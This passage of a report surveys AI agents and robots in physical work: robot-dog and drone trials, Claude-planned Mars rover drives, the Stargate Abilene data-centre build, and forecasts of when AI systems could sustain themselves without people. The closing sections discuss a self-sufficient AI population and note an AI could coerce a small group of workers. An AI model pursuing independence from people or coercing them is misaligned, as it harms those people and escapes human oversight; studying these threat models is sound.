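All of these models date from 2025, and Andon Labs, which ran the test, does not seem to have published scores for newer ones. Its Blueprint-Bench 2 tests a related ability, drawing a flat's floor plan from photographs. Doroshenko, whose newsletter tracks AI benchmarks, listed GPT-5.5 as the leader in May 2026 with a similarity score of 0.362, so working out a building's layout from images was still difficult for models at that point.

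### A robot dog and a drone

Models have improved much faster at setting up robots. For Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees who were not robotics experts spent a day trying to make robot dogs fetch a beach ball. They worked in two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, which was surprisingly hard. The team with Claude also nearly drove its robot into the other team's table when it told the robot to walk forward at one metre a second for five seconds without first checking the distance.

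*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried most of these tasks without a human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instructions and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the other team 361. Robotics engineers would presumably have been faster than either team, but an employer without robotics training who wanted a robot connected might now save most of a day.

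Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and tried to knock it back, but with too little control. People using handheld controllers had learned to nudge the ball home by watching where it went and correcting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball automatically, so the robot was capable of the task and the failure was in Opus 4.7's program. None of the tasks required Opus 4.7 to control individual joints.

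Models had similarly mixed results when flying a drone. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, they had to write software for a drone to find and follow a person in an office. Andon Labs divided the task into five parts and set a baseline for each with programs its staff had written with help from coding agents. Claude Fable 5's best attempts matched or beat the baseline on four parts, and its average performance did so on three. It did poorly at building a 3D model of the office from video, so it flew the real drone at a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. It followed a person better than the baseline program did, but it could not get from one room to another by itself.

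### Driving on Mars

NASA has used the language model Claude to plan routes for a much more valuable robot, the Perseverance rover on Mars. The rover drove two of these routes in December 2025, covering 210 and 246 metres (NASA JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer the rover live. Human drivers normally plan a series of waypoints, and the rover's own software avoids obstacles between them.

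Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude planned a drive for a NASA rover on Mars. Engineers gave Claude images from orbit, data on slopes and information from years of earlier drives. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a route, reviewed and revised its plan, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers ran the commands through a digital twin of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables for hazards and for compatibility with the flight software.

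The drivers also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. Ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely. Sand can permanently trap a rover, as happened to Spirit, an earlier rover, in 2009.

NASA said that human route planners had no input into the Mars rover's routes, but this can only be true of Claude's original plan, because engineers checked and adjusted the routes. The two successful drives therefore do not show that Claude could safely have planned them alone. The engineers still expect this way of working to halve planning time. Human rover drivers have never been to Mars either, so Claude was at no disadvantage in lacking a body there.

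### Touch and dexterity

Rovers and robot dogs don't do the hardest part of a fitter's job, which is using hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, Rodney Brooks argues that humanoid robots are unlikely to match human hands for decades. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and has built robots for more than 30 years. He dismisses Elon Musk's vision of humanoids as all-purpose assistants as "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune*, 2026).

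Most robot hands are still either suction cups or two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks says none has been strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Videos may show such a hand doing one task well, but the skill does not carry over to other tasks.

Brooks also thinks that robot companies are collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla plan to train their humanoids largely on videos of people using their hands. A video shows how the fingers move, but not how hard they press or what they feel. Other developers have a person steer a robot through a task hundreds of times, but that person usually receives little or no information about force and touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guesses that robots trained this way work to within 1 to 3 centimetres. The thousandth-of-an-inch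 step that a machinist can feel is at least 400 times smaller.

Supporters of the video approach point out that learning from large amounts of data has already worked for speech, images and text. Brooks replies that engineers first had to choose the right data. In speech recognition, they could build on decades of telephone research into which parts of a sound people need in order to understand it, but touch has no comparable store of recordings.

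However, other sensors can partly replace touch. Holson notes that a robot folding a towel doesn't need to feel it, because a camera shows whether the grip is good, and a precision of a few centimetres is enough. Some factory tools also detect a cross-threaded bolt by measuring how hard it is to turn. A demonstration by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson suggests that sight can partly replace touch in people too. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, a volunteer could still pick up and light a match, though it took her several times as long.

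This reply works best for jobs that engineers can identify in advance, since they can choose a suitable sensor or tool for each one. Brooks argues against a robot that can do any manual job a person can. His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in investors losing enthusiasm for humanoids. But his argument still allows for many specialised machines. Suction cups became common in parcel handling partly because companies adopted soft packaging that suited them. This is a real example of the kind of redesign Lee imagines with his bigger knobs.

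### Humanoid robots in paid work

Humanoid robots already do some paid work, mostly simple and repetitive. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia since 2024. Figure reported in late 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. These are company claims, and both jobs take place in orderly surroundings where every item has a known shape.

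Nobody seems to publish an independent count of humanoids in paid work. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, but shipments include robots for laboratories, exhibitions and stage shows. A robot in a factory also may not be operating autonomously. According to Epoch AI, the large majority of industrial robots follow fixed scripts or have a person steering them.

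Anthropic has built a broader index of how well robots of all kinds could do the physical tasks in American jobs. According to the summary published with *Project Pilot*, robots can already do three-quarters of these tasks, mostly in limited settings, but can compete with people on cost for just 0.3%. If these figures are roughly right, Lee's concern about repairs and wages still explains the scarcity of robot workers much better than a complete lack of ability does. A data centre may be one of the limited settings where robots are useful, because it has flat floors and many identical racks.

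### Model, interface or hardware

The models were mainly at fault in the office deliveries, judging by the comparison with a remote person. The model also seems to be at fault for failing to fetch the beach ball, since people managed it with the same robot. The same seems true of steering a robot dog around a corridor, though Berman and colleagues did not report a human comparison.

A person who had to control a humanoid robot's joints by typing 29 torques at a time would almost certainly fail to make it stand up, despite a lifetime of standing up. The model's failure is therefore poor evidence that it lacks some understanding that comes from having a body. The practical solution is to give the job to a fast controller, as with the cooling valve. Adding a cursor improved the results, so a better interface can also help even when the model stays the same.

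Hardware also limits fine handling. If a robot's fingers cannot feel or hold a small nut, neither a better language model nor a human operator can make them work like a fitter's hand. Better training may still improve what existing robot hands do. Sharrock and colleagues think the movement policy, not the language model, limits current demonstrations such as emptying a dishwasher. They expect the language model to matter more as policies improve and robots take on longer jobs.

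In the near term, an agent looking after a pump could use a robot to photograph it, if reliable navigation software got the robot there. Replacing the pump would still take a human fitter, or a robot with much better hands than most have now.

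## Building a data centre, stage by stage

Replacing a pump takes one fitter, but building a data centre takes thousands of people to install pipes and cables, and many others who do no installation. The campus OpenAI uses near Abilene, Texas, is the first site of Stargate, the company's programme for building data centres. It is a good case for separating these two kinds of work because its builders, lenders and regulators have published a lot about it.

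The developer Crusoe builds the campus on land that another company, Lancium, prepared. Oracle owns the computers and OpenAI uses them. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the eight buildings supply 824 megawatts to the computers and cost $31.2 billion, including the chips. Crusoe (2026) puts the campus's total capacity at 1.2 gigawatts, which includes power for cooling and other equipment.

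Workers began clearing the land in May 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the first of the eight buildings was fully working 16 months later, and the last two after 29 months, around 1 November 2026. Oracle has confirmed only the other six. Epoch AI's date for the last two assumes that they progressed as fast as an earlier building. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) gives a later completion date for one of them, 21 December 2026.

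The workforce grew quickly. The construction magazine ENR counted 2,785 people on site in late July 2025 (*Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job*). The highest figure, 7,000 a day, comes from a Crusoe post quoted in w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. It is a company's round number, but it gives an idea of the peak.

### Land, grid connection and permits

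Lancium chose Abilene in 2021, originally for mining bitcoin. According to Texas Standard, the attractions were plenty of open land, local energy from gas, wind and sun, and a generous tax agreement with the city and county. An agent could compare sites on land and energy using maps and public records, but local officials had to approve the tax agreement.

Work on the power supply also started early. The contractor Mortenson began building a 200-megawatt substation in May 2022, two years before anyone cleared land for the first data centre, according to Mortenson's *Abilene Data Center Development*. The substation was large enough for the first two buildings. Crusoe says it built and energised both in under a year, but that excludes the time spent on the grid connection. A developer starting with an empty field in 2024 would have struggled to build as quickly.

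The site's permit paperwork could be handled remotely, but a named person had to take legal responsibility for it. In August 2025 the air permit had to be updated to name a new owner. Meszaros (2025), in *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*, emailed the forms to the state regulator on the new owner's behalf and posted paper copies two weeks later. She works for an environmental consultancy in Colorado and did not need to be in Texas to do this. However, a named director at Crusoe had to certify that the information was true, accurate and complete, and the company's general counsel had to sign another form authorising him to do so.

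An agent could have filled in every box on these forms, but the certification had to come from a person.

### Design, finance and purchasing

Design began in March 2024, when about 25 people flew to Crusoe's San Francisco office to plan the project on whiteboards. The structural engineers then had two weeks to produce designs good enough to order steel from, and less than six weeks to finish the detailed models. The first steel reached the site within three months.

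The designers made the eight buildings as repetitive as they could. Each has four nearly identical data halls, 32 in all, and the outer walls use only four types of panel. This lets crews learn from one hall and work faster on the next. Repetition also makes a design mistake more expensive, because crews might repeat it in several halls before anyone notices. Each hall takes about 10 months, and the builders started the last six buildings in March 2025, before the first two were finished.

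The financing depended on having a tenant. For the first two buildings, Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a $3.4 billion joint venture, which borrowed $2.3 billion for construction. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025) reports that a Fortune 100 company had already signed a long lease on the whole project. The partners later expanded the venture to $15 billion and borrowed another $7.1 billion, according to CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*. Crusoe was founded in 2018 and had mainly mined cryptocurrency, so the tenant's promise to pay rent probably reassured lenders more than Crusoe's record.

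A project can also fail at this stage for reasons that hiring more electricians would not fix. Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the campus by 600 megawatts. *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites reports that financing talks had dragged on and OpenAI's needs had changed. Oracle called the coverage false, but the dispute was mostly about the rest of the project, and OpenAI confirmed that it had chosen to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took over the expansion.

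Purchasing went well, at least according to the electrical contractor, Rosendin. Its president, Justin Tinoco, told the construction trade publisher ACP that Crusoe had equipment waiting on site when the electricians were ready for it. When the existing substation proved too small for the larger campus, Crusoe offered to build a gas power plant. Within weeks, the builders were designing it and buying turbines.

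### Groundworks, installation and testing

By May 2025, the first two buildings had taken about 2.75 million hours of work, or nearly 1,400 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. Workers poured concrete, put up steel, hung panels, pulled cables and joined pipes.

Directing this work also took people on site. The general contractor, DPR Construction, managed 60 subcontractors, and the electrical and mechanical contractors managed another 30. Rosendin had committed 180 supervisors to the project when it had just over 1,200 people there, about one for every seven. The mechanical contractor expected about 200 supervisors for a workforce of just over 900. These supervisors could see at once that a crew had stopped or that two trades needed the same space. An agent would have to learn this from cameras or phone calls.

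Office staff nevertheless did some of the most valuable work. The builders had to swap some equipment, which threatened a delay of 154 days. Rosendin's general superintendent, Thomas Stemmerman, told ENR that 84 office staff, including people from the steel, mechanical and general contractors, helped to change the plans. They cut the delay to 28 days. A competent person could have done much of this by phone and computer, but it required dozens of people from different companies to change their plans together, and most tests of agents have not involved that kind of coordination.

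Commissioning means testing the equipment before use. Mortenson wrote detailed procedures for switching on parts of the electrical system while construction continued around them. Engineers commonly test cooling by running electric heaters in place of the computers, and test backup power by cutting the main supply. Software can collect the readings and send many of the commands. People still have to connect the heaters, look for leaks and make sure nobody is working on a circuit before it goes live.

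Published estimates of the staff needed to run the campus differ by a factor of ten. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*, reports that Oracle representatives have promised 1,000 long-term jobs, while the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed at about 100. In early 2025, before Crusoe announced the expansion to eight buildings, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that the company expected more than 100 full-time workers, including computer technicians, turbine operators and maintenance staff. The larger number may include jobs that are not needed to keep the buildings running.

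### What each stage requires

For each stage, the table shows how much a person could do remotely and the closest evidence from the agent tests in earlier sections.

| Stage | Possible over a network | Needs someone present | Needs legal responsibility | Closest evidence on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Compare sites, negotiate | Survey the ground, take soil samples | Buyer or tenant | Searched public agendas from 201 local governments |
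| Grid connection | Apply, model the demand | Build lines and substations | Customer and utility | Only general skills, such as drafting documents |
| Permits | Prepare and email forms | Attend some hearings and inspections | Official who certifies the forms | Luna's shop got its permits through Andon Labs |
| Design | Draw, calculate, review | Check site conditions | Licensed engineer or architect | Best model got 49% on questions about architectural drawings |
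| Finance | Prepare forecasts, negotiate terms | Inspect the site for lenders | Borrower, lender and tenant | Managed a shop's budget, at a loss |
| Purchasing | Compare suppliers, order, chase deliveries | Unload and inspect equipment | Buyer | Ordered stock, including 1,000 toilet covers for one bathroom |
| Groundworks | Schedule crews, track progress from images | Dig, pour, lift | Employer or contractor | Luna hired painters by phone |
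| Electrical and mechanical installation | Coordinate drawings and deliveries | Install, connect, supervise | Licensed contractors | Had trouble coordinating several construction documents |
| Commissioning | Write procedures, read sensors, send commands | Connect test equipment, find leaks | Engineer who accepts the system | Controlled small heaters and a greenhouse, with errors in physics |
| Operation | Adjust cooling, manage servers | Repair and replace equipment | Owner and permit holder | Chose air-conditioning settings in an office |

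All ten stages include some remote work, but the evidence on agents comes from much smaller or simpler jobs. Hiring a painter, for example, doesn't show that an agent can coordinate 90 subcontractors. Still, being legally responsible for the work need not take much of anyone's time. A company could have an agent prepare the documents for all ten stages and a few people review and sign them. The risk is that people with hundreds of documents to sign will stop reading them.

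### Delays that more workers would shorten

More workers help when a job is short of labour. At Abilene, crews moved from one hall to another as they finished each task, so a second crew could start in the next hall without waiting for the first. But Rosendin told ENR that it had not struggled to fill its crews, and it brought in workers from 37 states. This is consistent with the national shortage of electricians that Microsoft's president complained about, because a well-paid project can take workers from other employers, who then have to wait.

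Builders can also move work to factories. A Rosendin subsidiary elsewhere in Texas made 60% of the electrical infrastructure, which reduced the number of people Rosendin needed on site. DPR's panels arrived ready to hang. Its crews put up 15 to 20 a day and enclosed each of the first two buildings in less than eight weeks.

Extra workers on site do not make a transformer arrive sooner. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large power transformer. Suppose a developer orders one, starts building 60 weeks later and takes 50 weeks to finish. The building is ready in week 110 but has no power until week 128. Doubling the workforce might finish the building in week 85, but it would still open in week 128.

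Mortenson avoided some of this wait at Crusoe's Abilene campus by installing temporary units for three of the five main transformers in the new 1-gigawatt substation. The substation reached full power in March 2026, and Mortenson expected to finish replacing the temporary transformers in October. Waiting for the permanent ones could have delayed full power by about seven months.

Somebody with a computer, a phone and enough money could find and rent a spare transformer, so an agent might too. It would have to identify temporary units as an option and check that they suited the substation. This works only while there are spares. If every developer had an agent looking for them, the agents would mostly compete for the same few transformers.

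Gas turbines have similar waiting lists, so a developer that wants to avoid the grid by generating its own power may still have to wait. Turbine manufacturers can't expand production quickly because they also need factories, specialised parts and trained staff.

### The pause on Texas grid approvals

On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of data centres that developers wanted to connect to the state's main grid. The grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), stopped letting new data centres of 75 megawatts or more switch on, and postponed a study of how much power it could give the first group of applicants. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that developers had to disclose their funding, ownership, power and water use, and plans to limit noise and traffic.

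ERCOT had requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the grid had ever met, and about 90% of them came from data centres. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that when ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it excluded 373 projects totalling 302 gigawatts from its first study.

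In late September, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. That pause ended on 16 November, but there was no public sign by the end of the month that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. A developer could therefore get a permit to build and still have no date for a grid connection.

An agent could have helped with the paperwork. Before the audit, the utility commission asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use, and only 28 replied, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. The audit had more than 250 questions, which are tedious for a person to answer but suit an agent with access to the company's records. But KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of projects had answered by early December. However quickly they replied, the developers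 then had to wait for ERCOT.

Agents might make such queues longer, because a company that can prepare applications cheaply has less reason to apply only for the sites it wants. Texas already requires applicants to prove that they control a site and to disclose duplicate requests, and it may need stricter rules if applications become cheaper.

The delay is also political. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised to stop approving data centres after she takes office in January 2027. A developer can lobby, offer to pay more of the cost or move to another state, and an agent could draft the arguments for any of these. But having more workers or better software does not entitle the developer to an approval that elected officials do not want to give.

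The pause did not cover projects outside ERCOT's grid or those that supply all their own power. Abilene also had an advantage because its second substation had reached full power five months earlier. Once the paused projects get their approvals, their builders will all need electricians at once. This may cause a further delay, which extra workers can shorten, unlike the pause itself.

### Robots and planning software on building sites

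Most construction robots do one repetitive task. Some print the positions of walls on a concrete floor, while others drill holes in ceilings, tie reinforcing bars or finish drywall. In 2022 Cynthia Brosque and Martin Fischer, two Stanford researchers, compared ten such robots with ordinary methods. On average, the robots took less than half as long but cut costs by little more than a tenth.

The effect on a whole project is smaller. If a robot halves the labour for a task that takes 4% of the hours, it saves 2% of the total. On the first two buildings at Abilene, that would have been about 55,000 hours, which is a worthwhile saving, but the project would still have needed the other 2.7 million. Somebody also has to move the robot between floors, load its materials and finish the corners it can't reach.

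ALICE Technologies sells planning software that generates many possible schedules and compares their cost and duration. Buildots compares images from cameras on workers' helmets with the design to track what crews have finished. Neither program needs a language model for its main calculations, though an agent could use either as a tool. A vendor's claim that its software shortened a project is hard to check, because the same project can't be repeated without the software. Builders could get better evidence at sites with repeated buildings, such as Abilene, by using the software on some buildings and not on others.

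The accounts in ENR and ACP do not mention robots or AI planning tools at Abilene. The builders may have used them, but they attribute their speed to prefabrication, repetition, early orders and close cooperation. Neither account describes an agent running any part of the project. Luna's hiring of painters is much closer to what agents have done so far. The shop Luna managed had a budget of $100,000, about 1/300,000 of the cost of the campus.

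### What a developer's chief executive relies on

Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, doesn't lay cable either. He also had little relevant experience. TechRepublic's *Stargate's First AI Data Center in Texas* quotes an interview in which he said, "I've never built anything of this scale." He could lead the project because other people knew how to build it.

Crusoe seems to have left many of the technical decisions to its contractors. Stemmerman says they were told to ignore how others had built data centres and decide what would be fastest, most efficient and safest. This suggests that an agent in Crusoe's position could succeed with far less knowledge of construction than its contractors have. It would still have to choose good contractors and recognise when their advice served their own interests.

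Crusoe also used an unusual arrangement in which three main contractors reported directly to it, instead of two working under the third. Tinoco says this made the project faster but required "an extreme amount of trust" between the owner and the contractors. An agent would probably do better to hire one general contractor and pay it to settle disputes between the trades. This might cost more or take longer, but the agent would face fewer decisions that it has not yet shown it can make.

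An agent could take over some of the office work around these decisions, such as comparing quotes, preparing forms, updating schedules and chasing suppliers. People would need to check the steps that are expensive to reverse, such as ordering a transformer, because even a low error rate becomes serious over thousands of steps. In other parts of the job, the agent would depend on people, as Lochmiller does. Contractors would supply skill and labour, site managers would notice problems that sensors miss, and the company that owned the agent would provide credit and legal standing. Crusoe itself relied on its tenant's credit to finance the buildings.

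Trust is harder for an agent to get through someone else. Lenders and contractors might accept an agent's decisions if a reputable company guaranteed them, as Andon Labs guaranteed the wages of Luna's staff, but they would then be trusting the company more than the agent.

An agent cannot obtain legal standing of its own, and neither an agent nor a chief executive can get a grid connection while new connections are paused, however well they manage the project. A robot body would help the agent with some inspections and, if its hands were good enough, some of the installation. It would not allow the agent to be the responsible official on the air permit or make the transformer arrive sooner.

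## Whether AI systems could keep their infrastructure running without people

An agent that had directed the building of a campus like the one at Abilene would still need people to keep it running. Technicians would replace failed servers, turbine operators would keep the power on, and many more people elsewhere would supply gas, spare parts and new chips. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) asks when AI systems could manage without any of these people. It defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with all the chips, factories, power plants and robots they need, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

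### What self-sufficiency requires

Just to stay switched on, the AI systems would need robots to maintain the power supply, the buildings and the robots themselves. To grow, they could first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Cotra expects that they would then need more hardware, so robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power plants. To continue for centuries, the AI systems would also have to replace energy sources and materials that ran out, and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

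AI systems wouldn't need to take over all the work of running their infrastructure at once. Without people, large power grids would probably fail within days or weeks, but chips can last for years. If 5% of the working chips failed each year and nobody made new ones, about 60% would still work after ten years. AI systems that could keep the power on would therefore have years to learn how to make chips, although fewer copies could run in the meantime.

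Being able to run the infrastructure isn't enough to meet Cotra's definition. If AI systems could run a power plant through robots but its owner still employed people to do it, the systems might lose power soon after those people died. Cotra expects the gap between AI systems being able to do this work and actually doing it to be short, because AI companies and chip makers will want to automate their work as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years. That is plausible for software companies, which already use AI heavily, but less so for mines and power plants. Regulators can also hold up AI companies' own projects, as the pause on grid approvals in Texas shows.

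### Why the forecasts differ

In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She repeated the ten-year forecast in her debate with Lee in Asterisk. Lee put the chance of such a population existing within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

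Part of the gap comes from the durability of robots. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra asked whether he would trust the trend if production of good humanoid robots doubled every year. He agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably as production grows, but thought it much harder to predict when robots would become durable and easy to repair.

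The number of robots at work depends on how long each one lasts. Factories that make 10 million robots a year can keep 100 million at work if each lasts ten years, but fewer than 200,000 if each lasts a week. Repairs would raise that number, but many of the robots would then spend their time repairing other robots.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how quickly very capable AI could find a substitute for such robots. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems might direct people and robots in laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which could make AI self-sufficient sooner than humanoid robots would. Lee replies that although aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, engineers still can't build a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch, or a steel finger that heals when cut. He accepts that sufficiently clever AI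 would probably find a solution, but thinks it might take decades. Bacteria show that self-copying machines are physically possible, but not how long it would take to design useful ones.

Cotra's forecast depends partly on AI systems taking over AI research first. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she guesses that AI systems could matter more to that research than people do within about four years, and that perhaps a year later people would only slow the research down. She thinks the resulting systems could learn physical skills from far less data than current ones need. Reed doubts that anyone could develop such fast learners inside a data centre. If he is right, automating AI research would not remove the delays that Lee expects.

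Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the two camps also rely on different periods of history. People who expect slow change point to the past 100 to 150 years, when the leading economies grew roughly 2% a year and electricity and computers did not visibly raise that rate. People who expect fast change look back thousands of years, to when growth was perhaps 0.1% a year, and conclude that 2% is not a natural limit. Neither pattern is evidence about whether robots can maintain a chip factory, so progress in robotics is a better guide. Lee would change his mind if humanoid robots quickly became more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair. Cotra would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robots stopped improving over the next couple of years.

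### Directing people through cameras and earpieces

AI systems could reach a less demanding milestone while still needing people. Lee thinks this milestone, a society of people with cameras and earpieces, is possible. The AI would supply the expertise, so it would need people to do manual work but wouldn't need semiconductor engineers. Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough if they worked alongside millions of robots, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people.

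He reasons that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could use fragile robots and keep replacing them. His much higher figure comes from jobs at scattered sites, such as remote mines.

Globaia, which maps the physical supply chain behind AI, lists 109 stages and 394 sites. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five workers, so one post at every site would require about 2,000 people, which fits Cotra's suggestion of thousands. But the map covers only critical stages and leaves out most of the roads, cable routes and makers of ordinary parts that these sites rely on. At five workers per place, 10 million people would cover two million places. Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about how many places need someone nearby, and counting those places would help resolve this. Travelling repair crews would reduce the number of workers needed wherever a fault could wait a few days.

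The two figures may also describe different things. Lee has in mind a modern civilisation with all its products, while Cotra asks what it takes to sustain the AI systems. An AI population has no use for most consumer goods, but its human workers need food, housing and medicine, which other people or machines have to provide. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, about as many as Lee thinks an AI would still need in the earpiece society.

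Both numbers depend on the AI giving good instructions. The clerk in Luna's shop could recognise a bad instruction, but an untrained worker in a chip factory might not.

The number of people an AI needs affects how easily people could refuse to help it. Cotra points out that an AI that needs only hundreds or thousands of people could make do with a small group that it had coerced or that had willingly joined it. Coercing tens of millions would be much harder to do or to hide.

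### How fast robots could multiply

Some researchers expect an "industrial explosion", in which robots build more robots and the factories to make them, so that production grows ever faster. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages. AI first makes human workers more productive by directing them, much as in the earpiece society. Robots then replace the workers, making factories fully automatic. Finally, very small machines build things with great precision. Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start later and go more slowly than AI's improvement of its own software. The paper reports that the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, and tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots could double in about one year.

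*The AI Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure from American government data on what each of 398 industries buys from the others. The calculation finds the fastest rate at which all these industries could expand together if machines did all the work. In the simplest version, suppose that $100 worth of machines can pay for their own materials and repairs and also produce $59 worth of new machines a year. The stock then grows at a rate of 0.59 a year. If the new machines start producing as soon as they exist, the doubling time is

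0.693 ÷ 0.59 = 1.17 years, or about 14 months

The table shows how the full calculation reaches 0.59, and then how the result changes if people consume some of the output. Each row adds an assumption to those above it. Every plant runs day and night, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
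| Robots and computing replace labour, at a cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Equipment takes a month to become useful, and buildings six months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The calculation assumes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000 and can replace workers who earn $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it would save about $5,000 a week and pay for itself in six weeks. Lee's concern about durability applies here, because a robot that wears out beyond repair in less than six weeks would not earn back its price. However, if robots cost ten times as much and the work needed ten times as much computing, the growth rate in the second row would fall only from 0.79 to 0.46. This is a strong argument that expensive robots alone would not prevent rapid growth. The assumption that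 AI systems can already do every job in these industries is more doubtful.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that AI able to do all remote work could also operate robots, so the machines would soon follow. He adds that the growth rate describes an economy already devoted to making machinery. From today's starting point, he expects total production to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to take about four. Because these estimates come from connected groups, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Binder works at Coefficient Giving, where Cotra used to work, and Karnofsky began the project behind *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

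Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how many humanoid robots human-run factories could make. They put 2025 production at about 16,000, doubling every six months, but warn that the trend is unreliable because the industry is so small. If robots suddenly became good enough at the end of 2027 to create huge demand, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making the 100 million robots at the low end of Lee's range would take 20 years at a steady 5 million a year, or less than five years if production started at that rate and doubled annually.

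### Objections from logistics and supply chains

Data on whole industries can hide a shortage of one part. Denain and Rivière found that most robot components are plentiful, but that the world makes only enough precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint, for about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think manufacturers could expand production 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand were high enough. Chip-making equipment is much harder to copy than reducers, and Globaia counts 32 stages of AI's supply chain in which one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

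Mines and power plants also take time to build, which delays growth but doesn't necessarily cap it. If opening a mine takes three years and the number of robots doubles every year, builders can meet demand three years from now by starting eight times as many mines as they need today. The first few years would still be slow.

Energy may be a tighter limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that oil would largely run out after the economy had grown about fourfold. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage instead, the growth rate in the second row of the table would fall from 0.79 to 0.45. One reader commenting on the paper objects that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable power. More batteries would slow growth further, though factories could get by with fewer if they shut down at night.

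Another objection is that the tasks machines can't do hold back everything else. The economists Jones and Tonetti call these tasks weak links. They calculate that 87% of the growth in productivity from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks already automated. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers whose other tasks had been automated could move to that one. Production could then grow 20-fold before there was a shortage of workers.

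This is a good reply about economic growth but not about self-sufficiency, because it assumes people are still there. If everyone died, an economy that had automated 95% of its tasks would have nobody to do the rest. If the remaining 5% included fixing power lines, the automated tasks might stop too. An industrial explosion could therefore be well under way before AI systems could keep running without people.

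AI systems could keep running on a much smaller scale than today's industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the power use of a server with eight AI chips at about 12 kilowatts. If a 400-watt solar panel averages a fifth of its rated output, 150 panels and enough batteries could run the server without a grid. Such a server could match about 30 human brains on the central estimate used in the growth calculation, although the plausible range for that estimate covers a factor of 10,000. Robots that could maintain the panels and salvage chips from abandoned data centres might keep a few servers going for decades. Long supply chains are therefore a better argument against rapid growth than against survival. But even keeping a few servers going would require robots that can do unfamiliar repairs, which current robots do badly.

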